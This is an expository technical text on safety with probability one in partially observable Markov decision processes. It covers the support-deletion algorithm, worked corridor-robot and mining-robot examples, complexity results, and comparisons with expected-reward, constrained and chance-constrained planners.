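1. Start with $W_0$, the collection of all nonempty sets of states that contain no forbidden state.
2. For each support $B$ in the current collection $W_i$, look for an action after which every possible observation leads to a support that is also in $W_i$. If there is no such action, delete $B$.
3. Repeat step 2 on what remains, and stop after the first round that deletes nothing.

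In symbols,

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, B \in W_i : \exists a\, \forall z\;\; B_{a,z} \in W_i \,\},$$

where $z$ again runs over the observations that are possible after $a$. Each round depends only on the collection it starts from, so once a round deletes nothing, no later round would either. Every earlier round deletes at least one support, so the algorithm always halts. The supports that remain, $W$, make up the winning region for safety. Chatterjee and colleagues take the method from the theory of games with incomplete information, where the graph of supports has the name "knowledge-based subset construction".

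To see that the algorithm is sound, suppose that $B$ is still in $W$ when the algorithm stops. Every support left in $W$ has an action that keeps the next support in $W$ whatever the agent observes. If the agent starts with support $B$ and always picks such an action, its support stays in $W$ forever. The true state is always in the agent's support, and no support in $W$ contains a forbidden state, so the agent is safe on every possible run.

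The algorithm is also complete, meaning it never deletes a support from which the agent could have stayed safe. If it deletes $B$ in round $i$, every policy that starts from $B$ has a positive chance of failing within $i$ steps. In round 1, this is because each action has a possible observation that leads to a support containing a forbidden state, and the agent may be in that state. In a later round, each action has a possible observation that leads to such a support or to one the algorithm deleted earlier, and from there the policy has a positive chance of failing in the remaining steps.

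The safe policy in the first half of the proof depends only on the current support. So if any safe policy exists, there is one that ignores the rest of the history and all the probabilities. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) calls an action "allowed" if it keeps every possible next support inside the winning region, and proves that a policy loses its guarantee if it ever plays any other action with positive probability. For safety, the converse also holds. An agent that plays only allowed actions stays safe however it chooses among them, so it can, for instance, choose them to earn more reward.

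### The corridor, with and without a sensor

In the simplest corridor, the robot notices only whether it has fallen into a pit, and every move works. There are seven nonempty subsets of $\{1,2,3\}$ to examine:

| Support | After left | After right | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {0} | {2} | keep |
| {2} | {1} | {3} | keep |
| {3} | {2} | {4} | keep |
| {1,2} | {0} or {1} | {2,3} | keep |
| {2,3} | {1,2} | {3} or {4} | keep |
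| {1,3} | {0} or {2} | {2} or {4} | delete |
| {1,2,3} | {0} or {1,2} | {2,3} or {4} | delete |

The algorithm stops after the second round, which deletes nothing because each of the five remaining supports still has a safe move that cannot lead to $\{1,3\}$ or $\{1,2,3\}$.

The sets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ in the result show that the robot can stay safe without ever learning which cell it is in. If it may be in cell 1 or 2, it goes right and may then be in cell 2 or 3. Going left returns it to the cell where it began. It can alternate like this forever, visiting either cells 1 and 2 or cells 2 and 3, none of which contains a pit.

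Now suppose that the wheels sometimes spin and leave the robot where it was. Round 1 deletes $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ as before. This time the only non-fatal move from $\{1,2\}$, to the right, leads to $\{1,2,3\}$, and so does the only non-fatal move from $\{2,3\}$, so round 2 deletes $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Round 3 deletes the single-cell supports, which depended on those two. The winning region is empty, which agrees with the earlier argument that this robot has no safe policy.

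Adding a perfect sensor that beeps only when the robot is in cell 1 changes the outcome. After a reading, every state in a support must be consistent with what the robot heard, a condition that Junges and colleagues include in their definition of the graph of supports. The set $\{1,3\}$ fails this condition because a beep leaves $\{1\}$ and silence leaves $\{3\}$. The robot that had no safe move now goes right if it hears the beep and left if it doesn't. Only $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ can follow a reading, and all four are winning.

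The sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ are winning even if the wheels spin. From $\{2,3\}$, a move left leads to $\{1\}$ after a beep and to $\{2,3\}$ after silence. From $\{1\}$, a move right leads to $\{1\}$ or $\{2\}$. The robot can therefore go right after every beep and left after every silence. The sensor may often leave it uncertain whether the robot is in cell 2 or 3, but it rules out confusing cell 1 with cell 3, the only confusion that could be fatal. The first reading must come before the first move. A robot that starts in cell 1 or 3 and must move before any reading is as badly off as it was without the sensor.

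### What the algorithm costs

A POMDP with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ supports. For $n = 30$ that is 1,073,741,823, which a computer can still handle, since storing one bit per support takes only 128 megabytes. For $n = 60$ it is about $10^{18}$.

If a support is winning, every nonempty subset of it is winning too, because the same policy works with fewer possibilities to guard against. The algorithm therefore only needs to store the winning supports that are not contained in larger ones. In the corridor without a sensor, these are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, which between them contain the other three winning supports. Chatterjee and colleagues point to algorithms that work directly on such lists. The lists are often short, but they can be long in the worst case. For example, 30 states have about 155 million subsets of size 15, none of which contains another.

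Ignoring the supports that cannot arise usually helps more. The algorithm starts from the support of the initial belief, generates the supports that can follow it under each action and observation, and repeats this for each new support until no more appear. In the first version of the corridor, a robot that knows it starts in cell 2 always knows where it is, so only five of the 31 supports can arise, one for each cell.

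An agent always knows its own support, so the resulting graph of supports is a fully observed planning problem of the kind that Schmalz and Jain (2026) study in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*. One of their algorithms works backwards from the forbidden states. Whenever it finds an unsafe state, it removes the actions that could lead there, and a state with no actions left is unsafe too. Deleting supports this way takes time linear in the number of transitions, so the exact algorithm for POMDPs runs in time polynomial in the number of reachable supports, given the numbers of states, actions and observations.

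Structure in a model helps by limiting how many supports are reachable. The algorithm is tractable when that number is small, however many states the model has. A model with a million states has a million reachable supports if the agent sees the exact state, but a model with a hundred or so states can have billions if the agent sees very little.

Chatterjee and colleagues construct a family of models of the second kind. The process puts the agent on one of several loops without showing it which one. The loops' lengths are different prime numbers, such as 2, 3 and 5, and all their states look the same. The agent has one ordinary action for each loop, which is fatal in the last state of that loop and harmless elsewhere. It also has one escape action, which is fatal everywhere except in the last state of a loop. If the agent survives an ordinary action, it either moves one state further or returns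 to the start, with equal probability. It can see when it is back at the start.

On move $k$ the agent would be in the last state of a loop of length $p$ exactly when $p$ divides $k$. On move 6 it must avoid the actions for the loops of length 2 and 3, so it uses the one for the loop of length 5. On move 30 all three loops end together, so every ordinary action could be fatal, and the escape action is safe for the first time. A safe agent therefore has to count to 30. With the first ten primes the loops have only 129 states in total, but the agent has to count to 6,469,693,230, and its support is different at each of those moves. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an agent that randomises can still need exponentially many memory states, even if it wants only a positive chance of staying safe forever.

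A planner can sometimes avoid visiting every reachable support. Schmalz and Jain found their backward method too slow in practice because it had to work through too many unsafe states. A depth-first search that follows one candidate policy did well on existing benchmarks, since it often explored only a small part of the graph. But it can take time exponential in the size of the graph when many paths lead through the same states. Schmalz and Jain propose a third algorithm that starts with a guess at a safe policy and changes it only where it turns out to be unsafe. Its running time is at best proportional to the number of states that the smallest safe policy visits, and at worst polynomial. For a robot starting from $\{1,2\}$ in the corridor, this algorithm would examine only two supports if its guess were right.

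### Which questions have an algorithm

No algorithm can avoid exponential time on all models, because safety over an unlimited horizon is EXPTIME-complete. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) derives the hardness from John Reif's theorem about two-player games with partial observation, by replacing the opponent with chance. The problem is harder than the one in the 1987 proof because it has no time limit. A computer with a small memory can run for a very long time without repeating itself, as a 40-bit counter does for $2^{40}$ steps. If one player makes some of the computer's choices and an opponent makes the others, deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete. A POMDP with an unlimited horizon can simulate such a game, whereas the 1987 processes end after at most as many steps as they have states.

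Deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is also EXPTIME-complete. The algorithm needs one more test, because an agent could avoid danger forever without reaching the goal. This test deletes any support containing a state from which no sequence of allowed actions could lead to the goal. The algorithm repeats both tests until nothing changes. An agent that picks at random among the remaining allowed actions has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal in every sufficiently long block of steps, so it reaches the goal with probability 1.

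Other questions about POMDPs have very different answers. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, and Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, collect many of the known results. "Limit-sure" means that for every positive number, some policy fails with a probability below it. The last row of the table covers parity objectives, in which each state has a number and the smallest number that the agent meets infinitely often must be even. The temporal requirements that engineers use in verification can be translated into this standard form.

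| Question | Any policy | Finite memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with probability 1, for at most as many steps as there are states | PSPACE-complete | same | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| Safe forever with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | same | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Reach a goal with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | same | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| End in a goal with probability 1 after some finite list of actions, with no observations | PSPACE-complete | same | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |
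| Reach a goal with at least a given probability between 0 and 1 | undecidable | undecidable | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |
| Reach a goal limit-surely | undecidable | undecidable | Asadi and colleagues (2024); Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |
| Visit a set of states infinitely often with probability 1 | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |
| From some time on, stay in a set of states with probability 1 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |
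| Meet a parity objective with probability 1 | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol |

The row without observations is consistent with the NP-completeness result for agents that see nothing, because that result concerns lists of actions short enough to serve as a proof. Here the list may be exponentially long. An algorithm can still guess the actions one at a time, because without observations each action leads to just one possible next support. It needs to remember only the current support and a step counter, which takes polynomial memory.

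### Why the stricter demand is the decidable one

The question about probability 1 has an algorithm because the answer depends only on supports, the sets of states that are possible, whereas the answer for a threshold such as 0.9 also depends on the exact probabilities. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which an agent sees nothing and has two actions, wait and commit. Waiting moves it from a first state to a second with some positive probability, say $\tfrac12$, and it then stays in the second state until it commits. Committing leads to the goal from the second state and to a trap from the first.

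After $k$ waits, the agent is still in the first state with probability $2^{-k}$. Its belief changes with every wait, but from the first wait on, the support is always the same pair of states. The supports are enough to show that no policy reaches the goal with probability 1, because committing always carries some risk and an agent that never commits never arrives. Deciding whether some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.9 requires the actual probabilities, and waiting four times before committing is enough. The agent can bring its risk below any positive number by waiting longer, so the goal is limit-surely reachable. When an agent sees the exact state, limit-sure and almost-sure reachability coincide.

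In that example any positive transition probability would have led to the same limit-sure answer, but this is not true in general. Suppose a process secretly puts the agent in a left or a right room, with even odds. Each time the agent waits, it stays in the left room with probability $x$ and in the right room with probability $1-x$, and otherwise it drops into a lobby and remains there. When it commits, it wins from the left room, loses from the right room, and starts a new round from the lobby. It sees nothing at any stage. If it waits $k$ times before each commitment, it eventually wins with probability

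$$\frac{x^k}{x^k + (1-x)^k}.$$

With $x = 0.6$ and $k = 20$, this probability is about 0.9997, though the game takes about 55,000 rounds on average. Larger values of $k$ bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1. With $x = 0.5$, winning and losing are equally likely in every round, and no policy wins with probability above $\tfrac12$. The two versions have the same possible transitions and therefore the same supports, so an algorithm that uses only supports cannot distinguish them.

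Algorithms can calculate with fractions, so a question that depends on the probabilities can still be decidable. But over an unlimited horizon, a belief can hold a number to any precision, which in effect gives a small process unlimited memory. Questions about what such a process will eventually do can be as hard as questions about arbitrary computer programs. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol recall that the problem is undecidable even approximately. No algorithm can always tell whether the best probability of success is at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, even with a promise that one of the two holds.

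Some objectives are undecidable even at probability 1, because the best policies for them need infinite memory and use the probabilities. In a variant of the wait-and-commit process, a wrong commitment counts as a blunder, a right one scores a point, and both return the agent to the start. The objective is to score infinitely many points with only finitely many blunders, which is a parity objective. An agent that waits $k$ times in round $k$ blunders in that round with probability $2^{-k}$. The expected number of blunders is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, so with probability 1 the agent makes only finitely many. A policy with finite memory cannot keep counting higher, so its chance of a blunder does not fall towards 0, and if it keeps committing, it blunders infinitely often.

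A real controller has finite memory, so the finite-memory results in the table matter more in practice. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol show that if some finite-memory policy meets a parity objective with probability 1, then a policy with at most $2^{3d|S|}$ memory states does too, where $d$ is the number of different values assigned to the states. This bound makes it decidable whether such a policy exists, although for some of these objectives the policy has to remember more than the set of states the system could currently be in.

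### The gap between safe and unsafe

If no policy is safe with probability 1, then there is some p > 0 such that every policy fails with probability at least p. Safety therefore differs from objectives for which an agent can bring its risk as close to 0 as it likes but never to 0.

The deletion algorithm yields such a number. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive value of $P(s' \mid s,a)\,O(z \mid s')$ in the model, and let $b_{\min}$ be the smallest positive weight in the starting belief. If the algorithm deletes the starting support in round $i$, then for every policy

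$$\Pr(\text{failure within } i \text{ steps}) \;\geq\; b_{\min}\, \eta^{\,i}.$$

To prove this, we follow the actions of a deterministic policy and, after each one, choose an observation that leads either to a support deleted in an earlier round or to one containing a forbidden state. After at most $i$ steps, we reach a support containing a forbidden state. A support contains only states that the agent could have reached, so some run with these actions and observations ends in that forbidden state, and its probability is at least $b_{\min}\eta^i$. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it cannot do better than the best of them.

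If the corridor robot's wheels spin one time in a thousand, for example, the algorithm deletes $\{2\}$ in round 3, and the bound is $0.001^3 = 10^{-9}$. The true minimum over three steps is about one in a thousand, because a single spin is enough.

*The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves the gap without using supports. Suppose there were no gap. For any number of steps there are only finitely many deterministic plans, so one of them has the lowest risk, and by assumption that risk is 0. The agent can therefore act with zero risk for any finite number of steps. These safe plans form a tree in which each plan branches into its safe extensions. The tree is infinite but has finitely many branches at every point, so by König's lemma it contains an infinite path, which is a single policy that is safe forever.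 This argument is shorter but does not give a value for the gap.

The value can be absurdly small, because $i$ can be as large as the number of supports. In the process with ten loops, remove the escape action, and let the coin send the agent to a permanently safe place instead of back to the start. The agent is now in danger only if the coin keeps it on its loop for more than six billion moves in a row. If each loop is equally likely, the lowest achievable risk is

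$$\tfrac{1}{10} \cdot 2^{-6{,}469{,}693{,}229},$$

a decimal point followed by nearly two billion zeros. As with the forty universal variables, the figure depends on a fair coin. If the coin is stuck, the agent has a one in ten chance of dying.

The long delay also reveals a small error in a proof by Chatterjee and colleagues. They prove that an agent with any chance of surviving forever can reach a state from which it is safe with probability 1, but they assume that an agent without such a state has some chance of failing within as many steps as the model has states. The process with three loops has twelve states, counting the start and the fatal state. If the escape action is removed and the coin still returns the agent to the start, no state is safe forever, but the agent can make 29 moves on the loops without risk. The number of supports is a correct limit, and *Revelations* (2024) uses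 a limit of this kind. The result still holds because its proof works with any finite number of steps.

Because of the gap, limit-sure safety is the same as safety with probability 1. If a designer can push the risk below every positive number, some policy has no risk at all, and the deletion algorithm will find it. But Chatterjee and colleagues list threshold questions as undecidable for both safety and reachability. An example is whether some policy keeps the probability of ever failing below one in a million.

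## Why research aimed at expected reward instead

Research on POMDPs began with expected reward, and most of it still focuses on that, even though the probability-one question has an algorithm and the threshold questions do not.

### An objective inherited from operations research

Cassandra and colleagues, who helped bring POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence in 1994, credit Åström with proving in 1965 that an agent gains nothing from remembering earlier beliefs if it knows its current one. They credit Edward Sondik, who did part of the work with Richard Smallwood, with a method from the early 1970s for writing down the best expected reward from every belief at once.

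The method works because expected reward is an average. Fix a plan for the next $t$ steps, and let $\alpha(s)$ be the reward it earns on average if the true state is $s$. From belief $b$ the plan earns $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s)$, and the best expected reward is the largest of these sums:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_{s} b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

There are infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many plans of a given length, so a finite list of vectors $\alpha$ describes $V_t$ completely.

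The robot that may be in cell 1 or cell 3 of the corridor can be given a reward of 1 for surviving its next move. If it is in cell 1 with probability $p$, going right earns $p$ on average and going left earns $1-p$, so the best expected reward is $\max(p, 1-p)$. This changes gradually with $p$, so a planner can use the value at 0.999 as a close estimate of the value at 0.998. Whether the robot can survive with probability one changes abruptly, because a move that guarantees survival exists at $p=0$ and $p=1$ but nowhere in between.

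Until then, artificial intelligence researchers had mostly handled missing information with logics of knowledge, which assume that every action has a fixed outcome. Cassandra and colleagues note that one could judge policies by many criteria, then adopt the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, without arguing for it. Researchers seem to have adopted the objective along with the model, though this is an inference from the order of events.

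*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) compares the tradition of maximising expected return with that of formal verification, which maximises the probability of meeting a requirement such as a reach-avoid objective. Even in formal verification, researchers usually look for the highest achievable probability rather than requiring a probability of 1.

### What the planners promise about rare failures

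In the tiger problem, the policy that Cassandra and colleagues computed listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, and then opens the opposite door. The tiger is behind that door with probability

$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.03.$$

The problem repeats after each door, so an agent with this policy meets the tiger about once in 33 doors and has a 95% chance of meeting it within the first hundred. The algorithm is still correct, because this policy is the best one for the rewards and penalties in the model.

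A larger penalty would make the agent listen for longer, and each further sound in favour of one side divides the odds of a mistake by almost 6. But if the penalty is finite, the risk eventually becomes small enough that opening a door has a higher expected reward than listening, so the best policy opens it. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant disasters along with that of distant rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a crash a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.6% as much as a crash now.

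The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues tried had 23 states, and later planners gave up exactness to handle more. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes the main families of these planners. Point-based solvers such as Perseus and SARSOP approximate the best expected reward using a selection of beliefs. Monte Carlo planners such as POMCP and DESPOT simulate possible futures before each move and choose the action with the best estimated average reward. These methods scale well and often find good policies, but they don't guarantee correctness before deployment.

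Simulation can easily miss a rare failure, as in the example with forty universal variables. POMCP represents its belief by a sample of states, so it can also lose an unlikely state. A state with probability one in a thousand is missing from a sample of a thousand about 37% of the time, and the planner then acts as if that state were impossible.

Simpler shortcuts can miss common dangers too. In an article first published in 2001, Lusena and colleagues list a heuristic called "most likely state", under which the agent acts as if it were certain to be in the state it considers most probable. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 2 with probability 0.6 and in cell 1 with probability 0.4. Either move is safe from cell 2, so the heuristic may send the robot left, with a 40% chance of landing in the pit, even though moving right is safe from both cells.

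When an agent has to learn how its world works, the usual measure is regret, the reward it loses through poor actions while learning. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that regret is an average-case measure, suited to settings that tolerate occasional mistakes. Steier also surveys stronger guarantees, under which the learned policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. That probability concerns whether learning produces such a policy, not whether the policy avoids failure when used. The tiger policy above meets the standard with $\varepsilon = 0$, yet one in every 33 doors it opens has the tiger behind it.

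### Did hardness deter researchers?

The evidence mostly suggests that computational difficulty did not turn researchers away from the probability-one objective, although it is the usual explanation for the scarcity of guarantees. Chakraborty and colleagues give a version of that explanation when they write that most practical approaches rely on sampling because even the basic safety problem is undecidable. However, they are explaining why people use sampling, and by safety they mean safety with probability above a chosen threshold.

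The dates don't fit, for a start. Operations researchers had settled on expected reward by the early 1970s, more than a decade before Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis circulated their proof. Cassandra and colleagues knew the proof and cited it, and it did not stop them from working on expected reward, to which it applies just as much. (People can of course notice that their programs are slow without waiting for a theorem.)

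Expected reward is no easier to plan for than probability-one safety. Over a limited horizon, both problems are PSPACE-complete. Over an unlimited horizon, probability-one safety is EXPTIME-complete, while *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that maximising total expected reward is undecidable.

Finding an approximate solution is still hard in general. Besides their result on policies that use the whole history, Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy that uses only the latest observation and does at least as well as the average such policy. They translate a formula into a process in which a policy earns 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. If any policy satisfies the formula, the average is above 0, so a policy that does at least as well as the average must also satisfy it.

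Discounting gives expected reward one computational advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, everything after the first 149 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so a planner can ignore it and still come within 0.01 of the best value. (*Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes even near-optimal discounted planning as undecidable, which is too strong because the planner can stop at a finite number of steps.) A safe agent can't ignore the distant future, and in the process with ten loops it had to count past six billion.

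### Almost right is useful only for reward

That advantage suggests a better explanation. Approximation drove most of the progress in POMDP planning, and an approximate answer does not meet a probability-one objective. A planner that stops early with 95% of the best expected reward has still produced something useful. If it stops with a policy that is safe with probability 0.95, there is no probability-one guarantee, and raising that figure to 0.999999 would not provide one. This explanation is also inferred from how the methods work, not from motives their inventors reported.

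*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) plans more cautiously by replacing the average cost of a step with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If a step costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, its average cost is 1, but its CVaR is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 for $\alpha = 0.01$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible cost, which a probability-one guarantee would have to control. But the method works with sampled beliefs, and its bound on the resulting error contains a factor of $1/\alpha$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

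One weakness in this explanation is that a search for safe policies can be incomplete without being wrong, even though a claim of probability-one safety can't be approximately true. If an algorithm finds only half of the winning region, an agent that stays inside that half is still safe with probability 1, provided every support in it has an action that keeps the agent inside. Approximation is therefore possible as long as the only errors are safe supports treated as unsafe. Tools for expected reward don't produce errors of this kind, so researchers have to build separate tools.

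### Limits on expected cost

Many researchers who wanted more than expected reward chose constrained POMDPs, which require less than a probability-one guarantee. In a constrained POMDP, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit $\hat c$. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a rover in a cave to show how little such a limit can guarantee about a single run.

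The rover can take tunnel A, which has the higher reward, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving through rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. The limit on expected cost is 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a reading of tunnel A that is correct 80% of the time. Half of all runs produce the reading "rocky", after which the tunnel is rocky with probability 0.8 and the expected cost of entering is 8. In the other half, the expected cost is 2. A rover that ignores the reading and always enters tunnel A therefore has an expected cost of

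$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5,$$

and stays within the limit. Yet in half of its runs it drives into a tunnel that it has good reason to think rocky, although it could have taken tunnel B. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". The actual cost in a single run is 10 half the time, twice the limit.

A limit on expected cost also permits larger losses if they are rare enough. A limit of 5 allows a loss of $L$ with probability up to $5/L$, such as a loss of five million in one run out of a million.

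Ho and colleagues propose to apply the limit again after every history, counting the cost so far. The rover must then avoid tunnel A after a "rocky" reading but may enter it after a clear one. Its chance of damage falls from 50% to 10%. Some risk remains because a clear reading can be wrong, and the rover can rule out damage only by taking tunnel B every time. Ho and colleagues considered a worst-case constraint, which would give an absolute guarantee, but rejected it because they said it might be too conservative for agents that are always uncertain about the state.

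With $\hat c = 0$ and costs that are never negative, a constrained POMDP requires probability-one safety, like the zero-cost processes in the 1987 proof. Methods for solving constrained POMDPs may not cover this case, however. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first bounds, after a finite amount of learning, on both the average loss of reward and the average violation of the cost limit for an agent that learns by interacting with its environment. The theorem assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. No policy can if the limit is 0, so the theorem does not cover probability-one safety.

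Their algorithm also stores only the last $l$ steps. This changes expected costs by up to $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\kappa$ measures how fast old observations lose their relevance. If $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, storing 11 steps brings this bound just below 0.1. Even with only two actions and two observations, there are about eight million possible histories of that length. A designer can compensate for the error by lowering the cost limit, but not if the limit is already 0.

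### Limits on the probability of failure

A chance constraint can apply to accumulated cost as well as to forbidden states. In the version that *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses for agents that see the state, the total discounted cost must stay within a budget $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

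*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the various demands can be compared. A robot has to mine ore that is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1. It earns 100 for success, but each step of delay halves the reward. Each type has a fast mining mode that fails catastrophically on the other type. A safe mode works on either type with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot can also spend a step on a sensor that reveals the type.

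| Policy | Expected payoff | Probability of catastrophe | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine as type 1 at once | 45 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Try the safe mode once, then mine as type 1 | 39 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Repeat the safe mode until it works | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the safe mode up to twice, then use the sensor | 37 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Use the sensor at once | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A robot that maximises expected payoff follows the policy in the first row, which has a 10% risk. Under a chance constraint of 5%, the best deterministic policy is the one in the second row, with an expected payoff of 39. The robot can do better by tossing a coin at the start and following the first row on heads and the third on tails, which gives a risk of exactly 5% and an expected payoff of 41.25. Randomising helps here because it lets the robot use the full 5% risk allowed, but it never helps with probability-one safety.

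*RAO\**, an algorithm from 2016, is the best-known method for chance constraints in POMDPs. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) describes it as a search through beliefs that uses bounds on both reward and risk. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) points out two drawbacks. RAO\* searches only for deterministic policies, which can earn much less than randomised ones. It also uses optimistic estimates of the risk in parts of the problem it has not explored, so a user who stops it early may get a dangerous policy. In the paper's example, the limit on risk is 2/3, and RAO\* reports a risk of 1/4 for a policy whose true risk is 3/4.

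The RAMCP algorithm, an extension of POMCP, maximises expected payoff among policies whose payoff reaches a threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which is a related demand. Its risk estimates are pessimistic, unlike the optimistic ones in *RAO\**. It starts by assuming a risk of 1 and lowers this estimate only as its simulations find runs that reach the threshold. For $\alpha = 0.05$, it can stop once it has found enough of these runs to account for 95% of the probability. For $\alpha = 0$, it would have to find every possible run, including those with probability $10^{-15}$, so simulation alone is a poor way to reach a probability-one guarantee.

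Chakraborty and colleagues combine sampling with exact checking. Their method queries the DESPOT planner for its actions after various histories, generalises these into a controller with finite memory, and uses a model checker to calculate the controller's exact probability of staying safe. Checking a finished controller takes only polynomial time in the sizes of the model and the controller, even though finding one is undecidable in general. If the controller fails the check, the method uses the failure to improve its next attempt. The user specifies a threshold below 1 that the probability of safety must exceed, so even this recent method with verified guarantees doesn't directly require probability 1.

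### An exception: guaranteed payoff

In the 2017 paper with the mining robot, Chatterjee and colleagues require every possible run to have a discounted payoff of at least a threshold $t$. Among the policies that ensure this, they look for one with the highest expected payoff, or close to it. They call this task guaranteed payoff optimisation.

Requiring the threshold to be met with probability 1 is equivalent to requiring it on every run, as it is for safety, because discounting means that any run that falls short can no longer reach the threshold after some finite number of steps.

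The method first works out the best payoff that the agent can guarantee from each belief support. It assumes that the agent can observe its rewards, so that an action earns the same amount $r(B,a)$ from every state in a support $B$. The guaranteed value $f(B)$ then satisfies

$$f(B) = \max_{a} \min_{z} \left[\, r(B,a) + \gamma f(B_{a,z}) \,\right],$$

where $B_{a,z}$ is the next support, as before. The minimum over observations takes the place of the average in expected-reward planning, and the transition probabilities drop out. To solve the equations, the algorithm starts with $f = 0$ everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. This can take exponential time. But if rewards are never negative, which one can arrange by shifting them, every intermediate result is at or below the true value. Stopping early therefore gives a guarantee that is lower than necessary but still correct,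 the cautious kind of approximation that ordinary planners lack.

For the mining robot, the guaranteed value is 100 when it has mined the ore, 50 when it knows the type, and 25 when it doesn't. Trying the safe mode guarantees $\tfrac12 \times 25 = 12.5$, because in the worst case the robot is back where it started one step later. Using the sensor guarantees $\tfrac12 \times 50 = 25$, and the fast modes guarantee nothing.

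The agent tracks how much it still has to earn, measured in the value of the current step, and may take only actions that guarantee at least that amount. Suppose the threshold is 5. At first the robot may use either the safe mode or the sensor. If the safe mode fails, a delayed payoff is worth half as much, so the robot now needs 10, and the safe mode still guarantees 12.5. After a second failure it needs 20 and may use only the sensor. This is the fourth policy in the table. The robot's belief is the same at all three moments, because a failure of the safe mode gives no information about the type of ore. An agent in this problem therefore has to remember the remaining amount as well as its belief.

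The last step is to choose among the allowed actions. Chatterjee and colleagues modify POMCP so that it considers only allowed actions, both in its simulations and in reality, and call the result G-POMCP. It computes the support by set operations, separately from the sampled belief, so an unlikely state stays in the calculation even if the sample misses it. The guarantee therefore holds however crude the sampled belief is. Simulation alone seems unable to achieve this because, as Chatterjee and colleagues explain, the threshold applies to all runs, whereas a planner that works during the run examines only a few of them.

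A guaranteed payoff doesn't quite guarantee safety, though. If rewards are never negative, an agent that has already earned its threshold may take any action, including one that destroys the agent. Penalties for late crashes don't fully solve this, because discounting shrinks them. A designer who wants the agent never to enter certain states should restrict it to the winning region for safety, because that restriction applies no matter how much reward the agent has earned.

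### What the guarantee cost

Chatterjee and colleagues tested G-POMCP on standard benchmarks. In RockSample, a robot examines rocks with an imprecise sensor and collects the good ones, and in Hallway, a robot crosses a grid with traps.

| Benchmark | States | Preparation | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 7 | under 0.001 s | under 0.009 s |
| Hallway | 2,039 | 2.02 s | 1.308 s |
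| RockSample | 10,207 | 184 s | 0.816 s |

Three minutes of preparation for ten thousand states is short for a problem with an exponential worst case. The timings cover only G-POMCP, so they don't show how its speed compares with ordinary POMCP's. G-POMCP is probably somewhat slower, because every simulated step outside the search tree has to update a support as well as a state.

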